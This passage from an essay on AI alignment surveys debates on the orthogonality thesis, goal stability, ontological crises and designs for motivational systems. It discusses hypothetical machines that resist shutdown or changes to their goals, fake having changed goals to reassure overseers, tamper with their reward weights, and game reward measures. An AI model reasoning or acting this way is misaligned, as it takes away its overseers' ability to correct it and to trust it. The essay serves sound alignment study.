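The first two steps are plausible for almost any agent with long-term goals. The move from what the agent needs to what other people should do is less plausible. Gewirth argues that an agent who claimed no right to freedom would be accepting that others may take it away, and that this contradicts her judgement that she must have it. But a goalkeeper who must keep the ball out of the net to win will do everything she can to stop a shot, without thinking the striker does anything wrong by shooting. A defender of Gewirth can reply that the goalkeeper chose to play football, whereas no agent can choose to do without freedom. This makes the need more serious, but it doesn't explain why one agent's need would give other agents a duty.

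The step to everyone's rights depends on what "should" means. When the paperclip machine thinks that people should not interfere with it, it may mean only that interference would reduce the number of paperclips. By the same reasoning, it must accept that people have their own purposes and that, from their point of view, it should not interfere with them. It can accept this and still demolish the hospital, because it does not share their purposes. If "should" instead means that other agents have a reason not to interfere, whatever their own purposes are, the conclusion would restrain the machine. But the machine does not need to make that claim, because it could defend its power supply without it.

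*Bounding the impact of AGI* (Kornai, 2014) proposes using Gewirth's argument to guarantee that general AI is safe. No machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, however intelligent it is and whatever it wants, and Kornai hopes that a rigorous version of Gewirth's proof would limit behaviour in a similar way. However, a machine could ignore a proof of its moral duties and merely hold inconsistent beliefs. Kornai largely concedes this weakness, noting that people live with inconsistent beliefs all the time. He also asks whether machines would recognise humans as agents who deserve protection, since humans so often fail to respect each other.

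Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018) have since carried out part of his programme. In *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, they encoded the argument in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks logical proofs. Such a check can show that a conclusion follows from the given premises and definitions, but not that a machine with no interest in rights has to accept a premise about rights.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

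Müller and Cannon object that the argument for AI risk uses "intelligence" to mean both instrumental intelligence, which serves given goals, and general intelligence, which can also question them. They ask why a machine clever enough to escape human control would be unable to question its own goals.

They illustrate the difference with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while the general has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. Müller and Cannon argue that a Go program could become dangerous only by widening its view in this way, from the board to electricity supplies and human opponents. Once it can do that, they see no reason it would stop before considering whether winning at Go matters.

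They list four ways in which someone might explain why a superintelligence keeps a bad goal, and object that humans do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. Häggström answers each in turn:

| Possible explanation | Häggström's answer |
|---|---|
| It can't reflect on its goals | False, because a superintelligence can do whatever humans can do |
| It can, but doesn't | It will constantly review its instrumental goals; how often it reviews its final goals is an open question |
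| It reflects, but doesn't revise them | True except in unusual situations |
| It revises them, but doesn't act on the new ones | Impossible, because an AI's goals are by definition what it acts to achieve |

The third answer is the crucial one. A machine needs some standard of "better" to decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips. While it is still deciding, its only standard is the number of paperclips, and switching would normally mean fewer of them. Häggström's exceptions involve bargains and threats. For example, a more powerful machine might promise to build and maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if the first machine changes its goal, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds if the first machine refuses. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

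Müller and Cannon also list thoughts that a superhuman Go program is supposed to have, such as "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off", and others that it apparently never has, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. They call this distinction arbitrary. Häggström replies that the program could consider any of these thoughts, but that considering a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "wins more games of Go", keeping a promise is no better than breaking it when both lead to the same number of wins.

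This reply seems too quick, because Müller and Cannon obviously don't mean "better for winning at Go". Häggström anticipates this complaint and answers that if "better" has a fixed meaning, such as breaking fewer of the Ten Commandments or producing more pleasure and less suffering, the program could agree that keeping the promise is better and still not care. To show that it would care, one needs the four premises again. Häggström admits that if those are true, most of his reasoning fails. He also admits to some circularity. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser couldn't recognise a worthier goal and switch to it, he answered that a machine that did so would never have been a paperclip maximiser. This answer assumes that such stable goals are possible, which was part of what they were arguing about.

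Häggström has the stronger argument on the original charge. The general in the example doesn't have to ask whether the war is worth winning. She considers more and more of the world, but only in order to win, and a machine that did the same to make paperclips could be very dangerous. The argument for AI risk can therefore use instrumental intelligence throughout, provided the machine has it in a wide enough range of situations. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) argue in *Unsocial Intelligence* that every definition of intelligence involves judgements about which behaviour is desirable. If so, there may be good reasons not to call a machine intelligent if it never questions its goals, but the machine would be just as capable.

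Müller and Cannon's stronger point is that people do change goals that seem final. Häggström suggests that people do this because they don't know clearly what their final goals are, if they have any, and so try out different ones. But a machine might be just as unclear about its goals. His argument about the standard of "better" works best for a machine with one explicit goal, and is much less certain for one with many vague or conflicting goals.

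### Knowing what is right and not caring

Dung thinks Müller and Cannon have misunderstood the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals but not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers in the world and answer any question about what people ought to do, while its only final goal is to make paperclips.

Dung reports a suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, an engineer could not easily remove a machine's moral sensitivity without damaging its ability to solve other problems. Dung replies that moral ability still wouldn't supply moral motivation. This is a good answer if "responding" to suffering means only detecting it,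 but in people it usually includes being troubled by it, and Railton's idea may be that detecting suffering and being troubled by it develop together. His suggestion concerns what is likely rather than what is possible, so it is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but dangerous machines would be rarer if it is correct.

Dung argues that even if a strong form of internalism is true, and nobody can sincerely judge an act to be wrong without having some motive to avoid it, this provides no protection against a dangerous superintelligence. He considers amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well but feel no inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists usually accept that such people could exist, but say that an amoralist who calls killing "wrong" isn't making a genuine moral judgement, perhaps because he only means that other people call it wrong.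 Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, an internalist could conclude that it had not been sincere, but that would not have prevented the killing.

A realist could answer that the amoralist lacks some knowledge. Perhaps nobody fully understands what is bad about agony without wanting it to stop, so a being that knew everything would have to care. Even if that is true, a machine doesn't need to know everything to be dangerous. If the missing knowledge made no difference to its predictions, the machine could still be superhuman at planning, which is the possibility Bostrom describes.

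Dung also appeals to current practice in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to maximise a reward that its developers specify. Developers can train very capable game-playing systems on almost any reward, including foolish ones. Some systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles for ever. This shows that competence doesn't automatically correct a pointless objective, at least in games. Dung acknowledges that it is an open question whether the same variety of rewards could produce systems that can handle a wide range of complicated real-world tasks.

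### Whether learning usually improves goals

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working at OpenAI, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that a superintelligent paperclip maximiser is possible, but objects to what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis. He proposes a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis" instead. Some brilliant and widely read people care mainly about their next dose of heroin, but he thinks something has usually had to cause such a large separation between intelligence and goals.

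In statistics, the cosine of the angle between two variables (each measured from its average) is their correlation, so an angle of 90 degrees means zero correlation. Aaronson doesn't give a figure, but if the angle between intelligence and good goals were 80 degrees, the correlation would be about 0.17. If both followed a bell curve, agents three standard deviations above average in intelligence would, on average, be about half a standard deviation above average in the goodness of their goals. Roughly 30% of them would have worse goals than the average agent. A correlation of this size would matter a great deal to someone estimating the odds that an agent has good goals, but nobody could safely rely on it when building a single very powerful machine.

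Aaronson's main evidence is that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. He credits it with widening human sympathy and helping to abolish slavery and emancipate women. He argues that anyone who thinks knowledge makes people better can't also think that intelligence and goals are unrelated in practice. He also treats the Second World War as a test of the thesis on the scale of civilisations. In his view, the more moral side won partly because it attracted more of the best scientists and thinkers, while the academics who supported the Nazis were mediocre, with a few exceptions such as Werner Heisenberg.

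The war is weak evidence that intelligence makes people more moral, because many of the scientists on Aaronson's list of Allied talent were Jewish and could not have worked for Germany even if they had wanted to. Their choice of side is better evidence that a country loses talent when it persecutes scientists. The argument from education is stronger, but people who go to school already have some capacity for sympathy, which education can extend to strangers. It is not clear what education would extend in a machine without that capacity. A machine might acquire some by learning from human writing, though experiments are needed to determine whether current models have done so.

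Aaronson's better point may be that future AI systems need not pursue one goal single-mindedly. He observes that one could describe ChatGPT's goal as being helpful and inoffensive, as predicting the next piece of text, as both, or as neither. He thinks a system with partial and malleable goals, one of which is to seek and apply wisdom, would not kill people for the iron in their bodies. That is plausible, but somebody has to give the system the goal of seeking wisdom, or training has to produce it.

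Aaronson has since become more worried about AI in general. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post about Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book of the same name, he calls for governments to be more cautious, but says he still doesn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice.

### If the agent did find the moral truth

Suppose the four premises are true, and the machine spares the hospital because it knows demolishing it would be wrong. Whether people could live alongside such a machine depends on what else it knows to be wrong.

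Müller and Cannon mention some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and say that a superintelligence might accept them. They don't advocate this view, and they add that extinction need not involve harming anyone. Häggström points to a similar case in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. If the moral truth is that agents should maximise pleasure, a superintelligence would have reason to convert all the matter it can reach into whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to maximise pleasure. Kornai imagines machines that decide on moral grounds to start again with a single human family, as in the story of Noah.

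An agent that followed Gewirth's principle would be far kinder, since the principle protects everyone's freedom and well-being. But the principle also requires agents to help others when they can do so without comparable loss to themselves, and Gewirth thought it supported rights to economic democracy. A powerful machine that agreed with him might insist on changing existing arrangements for property and business, which many people would welcome and many would resist.

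Häggström argues that the possibility of moral convergence lowers the risk from AI but does not remove it. If the risk of catastrophe would otherwise be 10%, a 30% chance of convergence would reduce it to 7%, but only if the moral truth favours human survival. Dung remarks that if human extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. Few people would readily accept this. Those who think designers can choose a machine's goals face the same difficulty, since they must decide whether to aim for what is right or for what people want. Some propose avoiding this choice through a social contract between people and machines, with terms that both could accept without agreeing about morality.

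## Whether goals survive learning and self-modification

An agent's goals might change without any moral insight, either because the agent edits them on purpose or because they shift as it learns. Predictions about paperclip machines usually assume that neither will happen much. In these predictions, a machine redesigns itself, learns far more physics than its makers knew, and still has the goal of making paperclips. The argument for this assumption is good, but it has exceptions and covers only changes that the agent foresees.

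### Judging a new goal by the old one

Suppose a machine's only goal is to make paperclips, and its owner proposes to change that goal to making only thumbtacks. As Häggström argued, the machine can judge the proposal only by its current goal. So it predicts what it would do with each goal and compares how many paperclips would result.

Suppose the machine's factory would make 10 million paperclips over ten years if its goal stayed the same. If the owner changed the goal to making thumbtacks, the machine would finish the 200,000 paperclips already on the production line and then make 12 million thumbtacks. The machine judges this change by its present goal, under which 10 million paperclips are better than 200,000, so it refuses. If it thought there was a 10% chance that the owner would make the change anyway, it would give up as many as 980,000 paperclips to remove that risk. But if the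 owner succeeded, the machine would defend its new goal just as firmly.

Bostrom calls this reason for keeping final goals "goal-content integrity". It doesn't apply to instrumental goals, which a sensible agent changes all the time. The paperclip machine will drop the goal of acquiring Swedish steel when Brazilian steel gets cheaper. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping its final goals may be more fundamental than survival. A program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, provided another copy with the same goal carries on.

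The argument holds only if the agent ranks outcomes by its present goals, and some agents might not. *Goal Changes in Intelligent Agents*, by Herd, Read and colleagues, describes offering someone an implant that produces permanent ecstasy, pausing just long enough for him to look after his physical needs. If he judges the offer by his present goals, such as bringing up his children well, he will refuse, because the implant would make him stop caring about them. If he wants the largest total of future rewards, he will accept. A machine that learns from rewards might also try to maximize its future rewards by rewiring its own reward system, which researchers call wireheading. Herd and colleagues worry that it would then see people as a threat to its supply of rewards.

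Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, describe the same behaviour differently. They think that if a machine tampers with its paperclip counter, its goal was always a high number on the counter rather than paperclips, and its makers misunderstood that goal. On this description the goal has not changed, though the makers are no better off.

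An agent may also have a reason to protect a goal but be unable to do so. A medical student may be determined never to become callous, yet become callous over twenty years without deciding to.

### Four reasons to change a goal on purpose

Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent might deliberately change its final goals. One is signalling. A trader whom nobody trusts will miss good deals, so she would gain by coming to value keeping her promises for its own sake, if her partners could verify the change. Another arises when other people have preferences about the agent's goals. If a rich aunt will leave her money only to a nephew who sincerely loves opera, he has a reason to start loving it.

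An agent may have reason to change its goals if it has preferences about them, like a selfish man who wants to become compassionate. It may also have reason to drop a goal because storing or processing it uses resources. Suppose a paperclip machine has a long set of rules for valuing paperclips made from rare alloys. Storing the rules uses resources that could make 50 paperclips a year. Each year there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the rules will improve a decision, by the equivalent of about 1,000 paperclips. The average gain is one paperclip a year, which is less than the 50 lost to storage, so the machine should delete the rules.

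In all four situations, the agent still decides according to its old goals. The nephew, for example, takes up opera because he wants the money. These situations are exceptions to the rule that agents keep their goals, but the reasoning behind the rule still holds. Someone who knew an agent's goals and circumstances well enough could predict when it would make such a change.

People seem to be less careful about preserving their goals. Bostrom gives the example of someone who doesn't especially like children but decides to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake. He suggests that this person may already want to become someone who cares in that way, or may want the experience of being a parent. These explanations are plausible, but with enough ingenuity one could explain almost any change in goals this way.

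### A paperclip machine that comes to care about people

Miller and colleagues (including Häggström, who defended stable goals against Müller and Cannon) illustrate the signalling exception with a story. A paperclip machine with less than human intelligence makes itself more intelligent to make more paperclips. When it reaches human level, it realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after them, but they would know that it had no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and its programmers' desires.

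The paper doesn't give figures, but invented ones show why the machine might do this. Suppose that with its old goal it has a 5% chance of surviving and would make 10 million paperclips if it did, for an average of 500,000. With the new goal it has a 90% chance of surviving and would make 4 million paperclips while also serving its programmers, for an average of 3.6 million. An agent that cared only about paperclips would choose the new goal.

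The machine then notices that everyone else still has reason to fear it, so it gives equal weight to paperclips, its programmers and the flourishing of humanity. It also simplifies its code so that people can verify the change. Eventually it becomes powerful enough to turn everybody into paperclips, but it no longer wants to. It searches its code for a hidden program that its earlier self might have planted to restore the old goal.

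An agent would usually change its own goal only if three conditions hold. It must expect the change to serve its old goal better. It must care how others will treat it. And others must be able to observe its goals at least partly, because otherwise the change would gain it nothing. Miller and colleagues admit that the agent would do even better if it could convince people that it had changed when it hadn't, so their argument depends on people being able to tell a real change from a faked one.

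Miller and colleagues present the story as a counterexample to their "strong" version of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. (Yudkowsky's strong thesis is a different claim, about how hard it is to make an agent with a given goal.) The story doesn't count against their "weak" version, which holds that for each such pair of intelligence level and goal, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. Miller and colleagues also accept that a machine far more powerful than everyone around it could keep any goal.

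Even so, when the machine decides to rewrite itself, it is still a paperclip maximiser of human-level intelligence among people who can switch it off. That combination of goal and intelligence is therefore possible in that environment, though it doesn't last. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that one could instead treat such cases as exceptions to goal-content integrity, and that seems the more accurate description. They prefer to count them against the orthogonality thesis because a more intelligent machine understands better when a change would be worthwhile, so its goals come to depend on its intelligence.

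A series of goal changes can end very badly by the standard of the original goal, even if each change is sensible when it is made. Suppose a paperclip machine and a thumbtack machine form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that weights both products equally. A stronger machine that wants thumbtacks and no paperclips then demands that they adopt its goal or fight. If fighting would leave 10 million of each product, their shared goal scores that outcome as 10 million. If joining would produce 30 million thumbtacks and no paperclips, their goal scores that as 15 million, so they join. The paperclip machine now wants to get rid of paperclips, although it agreed to every step. It could have protected itself by refusing in advance any later change that was worse by its original goal, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

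The story ends among thousands of equally advanced machines that compete for the resources they need to survive. Each day every machine is paired with another in a game where the only reliable way to promise cooperation is to have visible goals that favour it. Let *p* be the share of a machine's utility function devoted to influencing others, leaving 1 − *p* for its other goals. If a higher *p* brings more resources, and any machine that falls slightly behind dies, then *p* approaches 1 among the survivors. They might all end up with nearly the same goal, or they might settle into a mixture of aggressive and passive machines, since aggression works best when most others are passive. An agreement to limit *p* would help them all, but each would have an incentive to break it in secret.

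### Ontological crises

An agent's goal is defined in terms of its ontology, meaning its model of what exists. If learning leads the agent to replace that ontology, its goal may not be well defined in the new one. De Blanc (2011) calls this an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model without clearly defined atoms, it has to work out what it now wants.

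A designer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own rewards, as in AIXI, but de Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the agent might manipulate its rewards.

He proposes translating the goal instead. Let U₀ be the utility function for states of the old model. The agent needs a translation φ that gives, for each state *s* of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state *t* of the old one. The new utility function is then

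$$U_1(s)=\sum_t \varphi(t\mid s)\,U_0(t)$$

De Blanc chooses φ by looking for translations between the old and new models, in both directions, that let each model simulate the other. The agent could take a state in the new model, translate it into the old model, predict the effect of an action there, and translate the predicted state back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree on what the agent will see. A program searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

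In de Blanc's worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five places. The table shows the best translation his program found in ten runs. The last column shows what would happen if the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places instead.

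| New place, from the left | Corresponds to old place | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was old place 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal survives, and the agent walks to the new right end. It is less clear whether the other goal does, because the place that was both third from the left and second from the right in the old corridor corresponds to two different places in the new one. The method sends the agent to the second from the right. A programmer who had meant "third from the left" would be disappointed, but the agent could not have worked out from the old model which she meant.

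De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for models with finitely many states, and would take too much computation for large ones. The corridor is also an easy case, because nearly everything in the old model has an obvious counterpart in the new one. No translation could preserve much of the goal in an example from Miller and colleagues, where an agent wants to maximise the number of souls that go to heaven and then finds out that heaven doesn't exist.

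Goal-content integrity gives an agent a reason to carry its old goal into its new model as faithfully as it can, but is of limited help in choosing how. The agent is supposed to judge each option by its present goal. However, when its model changes, that goal may not rank the possible translations at all. The agent then has to choose a translation in some other way, and nobody has shown that very different agents would choose alike.

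People often get through such crises well. Herd and colleagues discuss a Christian who loses her faith and goes on helping the poor. At first she may have helped because God commanded it, but over the years helping became rewarding in itself, so it no longer depended on the belief. They call this motivation drift. The same process leads people to collect stamps while their neighbours go hungry, and designers might want to prevent it by fixing a machine's goals permanently. But the machine would have no other motives to guide it when its understanding of those goals changed. A machine with the permanent goal of making people happy might behave well for years, then learn more about brains and conclude that it should force heroin on everyone. Herd and colleagues conclude that preventing one kind of goal change tends to make another kind more likely.

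### Obliqueness and the will to think

If an agent's goals are stated in terms of its model of the world, and learning changes that model, then its goals will depend partly on how much it has learned. This is one reason for what Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the obliqueness thesis, which holds that greater intelligence tends to change what agents want without making them all want the same thing. She rejects both Yudkowsky's strong orthogonality thesis and the view that goals converge on a single point as intelligence increases.

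Taylor also doubts that an agent divides neatly into beliefs, which improve with learning, and values, which stay fixed. No agent with limited computing power can maximise expected utility exactly in a complicated world. An unintelligent agent will therefore tend to have inconsistent preferences. As it becomes more intelligent, it will have reason to change them so that they are more consistent.

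A further argument is that different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behaviour. The walker in the umbrella example, who put the chance of rain at 0.6, took her umbrella because that was worth 5 to her and leaving it was worth 4. A second walker might put the chance of rain at 0.75 and value taking the umbrella at 4 on a wet day and 8 on a dry one. She might value leaving it at 0 on a wet day and 16 on a dry one. For her, taking the umbrella is worth 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 8 = 5, and leaving it is worth 0.25 × 16 = 4. An observer couldn't tell from this choice which walker thought rain more likely or which cared more about dry days. Taylor concludes that if beliefs don't vary freely with intelligence, it would be surprising if values did.

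She rightly considers this weaker than the argument from limited computing power. An observer might be unable to separate an agent's beliefs from its values even if the agent stores them separately, as a program with an explicit utility function does. Her case is more convincing for brains and trained neural networks, where nobody wrote the values down in one place.

The philosopher Nick Land thinks goals converge as intelligence increases, though not on anything moral. Bostrom and others hold that agents with many different goals will seek survival, resources and greater intelligence as means to those goals. Land thinks intelligent agents come to want these things for their own sake, most importantly intelligence. *Of Machines and Monkeys*, a blog post about Land's argument, compares such agents to a society that pursues wealth as an end in itself. Someone who believes in a separate final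 goal would say that this society has confused means with ends, but Land denies that there is any higher end.

In *Book review xenosystems*, Taylor explains Land's idea of a "Will-to-Think", a drive to reflect on everything, including one's own values. Land sees the alternative as deliberate stupidity, which is likely to lose in a fight. Taylor thinks this argument defeats the less technical versions of orthogonality, in which intelligence should simply serve the values people already have.

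Land's claim needs some process that would turn thinking from a useful means into a final goal, because an agent can think as hard as any rival without wanting to think for its own sake. A paperclip machine has reason to study physics if physics leads to more paperclips. More intelligence also isn't always useful. In a footnote, Bostrom mentions the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a good rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

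### Selection among competing agents

Natural selection might prevent an AI's initial goal from lasting. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis*, an early version of the argument, describes an AI that doesn't waste resources on paperclips and so gradually displaces the AIs that do. It compares giving an AI an initial goal to balancing a pencil on its point, which works until the first puff of wind.

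Suppose two machines start with equal resources. One doubles its resources every year. The other spends 2% on paperclips each year and reinvests the rest, so its resources grow by a factor of 1.96. It will have about half the resources of the first machine after 35 years, and about 13% after a century. But a patient paperclip machine would reinvest everything and make its paperclips later, growing exactly as fast as the first machine while keeping its goal.

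*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, grants that a machine could pursue science and resources "for now" in this way. Its author accepts that paperclip maximisers are possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent kind, but disputes the expectation that a machine which keeps improving itself will stay devoted to a crude goal it happened to acquire in training. Such a machine would have to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent every time its understanding of physics changed radically. It would also have to reject changes to its motivation that would make it more adaptable, while fighting off rivals that pursue power directly. The author argues that this extra work puts the machine at a disadvantage, which in a close enough race decides who survives.

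The post doesn't estimate how much keeping a goal would burden a machine. The burden could be tiny, since the machine might store a description of a paperclip and not consult it for a thousand years. Even if the burden is large, being free of it needn't favour intelligence. A commenter pointed out that ants are extremely successful without being clever, and suggested that swarms of simple programs that copy themselves quickly might beat sophisticated ones. The author replied that ants aren't competing to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt.

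Human history is the post's main example of goals that grow with intelligence. Evolution gave people an urge to explore the next valley, and they now map the radiation left over from the Big Bang. This is good evidence that goals can change a great deal as minds develop, but weaker evidence that they move towards intelligence in particular, because the same minds also built Las Vegas, as the author acknowledges.

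A machine with a crude goal might need to win only once, which the author calls the "real crux". If it took control of everything before its rivals could outgrow it, selection among competitors would stop. The author replies that a ruler of the universe would still need intelligence to repair itself, control its descendants and prepare for threats it can't foresee. That is true, but the ruler could want intelligence for these purposes and still want paperclips most. Miller and colleagues draw a similar distinction, expecting goals to change under competition and to last where one agent has no serious rivals.

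Several commenters objected that the post attacks a claim nobody had made. One argued that even the strong orthogonality thesis is about what someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could design. It doesn't imply that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition, and the commenter thought some were obviously more likely than others. The author answered that the thesis describes intelligence and goals as orthogonal, which is what the post disputes. The commenters are right about what the thesis claims. But some people do move from "possible" to "likely", a step that *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses* criticizes. The post is relevant to them because anyone predicting what a machine will want after long competition needs to consider what competition rewards.

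### What changing goals would mean for people

A dangerous machine would not necessarily become safer if its goals changed, though people often hope it would. The paperclip machine learns to value humanity because people can switch it off and check its code, and its new goals protect people even after it no longer needs their approval. Among thousands of rival machines, the same reasoning would lead it to value whatever impressed those machines, and people might have nothing to offer them. Land's view is no more comforting, since a machine that wants ever more intelligence could use the Earth for computers as readily as a paperclip machine could use it for paperclips. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a machine seeking intelligence might be indifferent to human survival.

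Good goals can drift as well as bad ones. If safe goals are rare and nothing steers the drift towards them, a safe machine is more likely to become dangerous than a dangerous machine is to become safe. As an invented example, suppose that a machine drifts to a new goal at random, and that 5% of the possible goals would let people live safely alongside it. A dangerous machine would then have a 5% chance of becoming safe, while a safe machine would have a 95% chance of becoming dangerous.

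Developers would want a machine's good goals to last, but they would also want to be able to correct any mistakes in them. If a hospital discovered that its machine was aiming for cheerful patients instead of healthy ones, the machine might resist attempts to correct its goal.

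## The kinds of motivational system that could be built

The hospital's machine would resist correction if it scored every outcome by a fixed rule that counted only cheerful patients, but it might accept correction if it treated the doctors' complaints as evidence that it had misunderstood what they wanted. These are two of several designs for a motivational system. Engineers can build some of them today, at least in simple forms, while others have only been proposed.

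### Maximising a fixed score

The most familiar design is a planner like the one in the steelworks example. It stores a utility function and a model of the world, and takes the action with the highest expected utility. Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, calls this the "standard model" of AI, in which people supply the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it.

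This works well in chess, where the rules define winning completely. Outside such cases, Russell thinks there is very little chance that people can write down everything they care about. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, imagine a domestic robot that correctly works out that the family pet is nutritious and cooks it, because nobody has told it how the family feels about the animal. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, point out that a machine instructed to satisfy people's preferences, whatever they are, might alter people's brains so that they want only what is easy to provide.

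A maximiser with the wrong utility function is also hard to stop. Omohundro (2008) argued that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off unless its designers took special precautions. It can't win games while it is off, and its utility function gives it no reason to think that people might be right to stop it.

Programmers routinely build maximisers for narrow tasks with a clear score, but nobody knows how to write a utility function that covers everything a hospital's machine should consider.

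### Seeking a reward signal

Programmers can avoid writing a full utility function by rewarding good results as they occur. A reinforcement learning system usually stores either an estimate of the future reward from each act or a rule that maps situations directly to acts. A system whose final goal is the reward itself, such as AIXI, is a reward seeker.

Suppose the hospital's machine gets its reward from a patient questionnaire. It could improve the results by sending unhappy patients home before they can answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) calls this reward gaming, because the machine exploits a flaw in what the reward measures. Editing the answers would be reward tampering, because it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better questionnaire might prevent gaming, but to prevent tampering the hospital would have to protect the software, the hardware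 and the people who give the feedback.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) distinguishes changing the reward function from corrupting the information it receives. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) illustrates the problem with a simulated agent whose task is to gather diamonds. The program that rewards it has one weight for diamonds and another for rocks, and the agent can reach a place where it can change them. In simplified form, its reward is

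$$R = w_D D + w_K K$$

where D and K are the numbers of diamonds and rocks it gathers. Suppose the intended weights are 1 for diamonds and 0 for rocks, and that in a day the agent can gather either 3 diamonds or 20 rocks. Working honestly earns it 3. If it first changes the weight for rocks to 1, it can earn 20. It might also persuade the user to make the change.

One remedy is to make the agent judge its plans by the weights it has now. A day of gathering rocks is then worth nothing, so the agent has no reason to change the weights. But it now has a reason to stop the user from changing them, which is the problem of goal-content integrity again. Designers could try to remove that reason by making the agent plan as if the weights would never change. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* uses cause-and-effect diagrams to look for designs without such incentives,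 and claims that its principles hold however capable the agent becomes.

Reinforcement learning is widely used, and systems trained with it do game their rewards. Some, for example, have collected points by moving in circles. It is less clear how often training produces an agent that wants reward for its own sake.

### Stopping at "good enough"

A satisficer stores a utility function and a threshold. It considers plans one at a time and takes the first that reaches the threshold. The economist Herbert Simon introduced the term in the 1950s to describe how people and firms make decisions when they can't compare every option.

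Suppose the machine must find a plan with at least a 95% chance of keeping the hospital supplied with insulin all winter. Ordering from the usual supplier has a 97% chance, ordering from two suppliers has a 99% chance, and seizing control of the insulin factory has a 99.9% chance. A maximiser whose only goal was to maintain the supply would seize the factory. A satisficer that considered ordinary plans first would order from the usual supplier and stop looking.

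The threshold doesn't rule out seizing the factory, though. If the satisficer happened to think of that plan first, it would go ahead. It might also reach its target by writing a second program that maximises the insulin supply and leaving the job to that. Its safety depends mostly on the order in which it considers plans. (Bostrom's agent that wants only 32 paperclips is not a satisficer, because it still maximises its chance of success.)

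Jessica Taylor's "quantilizer" is an attempt to fix this. It starts from a range of acts that a careful person might take, each weighted by how likely that person is to take it, and chooses at random from the best 1%. If an act drawn from the whole range has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, an act drawn from the best 1% has at most a one-in-10,000 chance, even if every disastrous act is in that 1%. But the machine's choices can't be much better than unusually good human decisions, and the guarantee weakens if the machine makes thousands of such choices.

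Programs often stop at a good enough answer to save time, so satisficers are easy to build for tasks where somebody can score the plans.

### Rules that outrank the goal

A rule-bound agent has a goal and a list of prohibitions. It rejects any act that violates a prohibition, however much the act would serve its goal, and chooses the remaining act that serves the goal best.

A simple rule often forbids too much. In *Goal Conflict in Designing an Autonomous Artificial System*, Muraven (2017) notes that a machine trained never to hurt a human might be unable to give an injection. Its designers could add an exception for medical treatment, but they would then have to define medical treatment.

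Risk is another problem for rules against killing. Every ambulance journey has a tiny chance of killing a pedestrian, so a rule against doing anything that might kill someone would forbid all ambulance journeys. If the rule instead forbade only acts with more than a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone, the machine could perform 10,000 acts that each carry a one-in-2,000 chance and kill about five people without breaking the rule.

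Designers could instead give safety absolute priority, so that no amount of any other benefit could make up for losing some of it. Mathematicians call such a ranking non-Archimedean, and *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that safe AI needs one. Absolute priority makes sense for a clear instruction such as "switch off now", but it works badly for things that come in degrees. A machine that gave absolute priority to avoiding accidents would cancel a day's operations to make an accident one-billionth less likely.

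Factories already use robots that stop whenever somebody opens a safety gate. A machine can easily detect an open gate, but nobody has found an equally clear test for harm.

### A machine that doesn't know what people want

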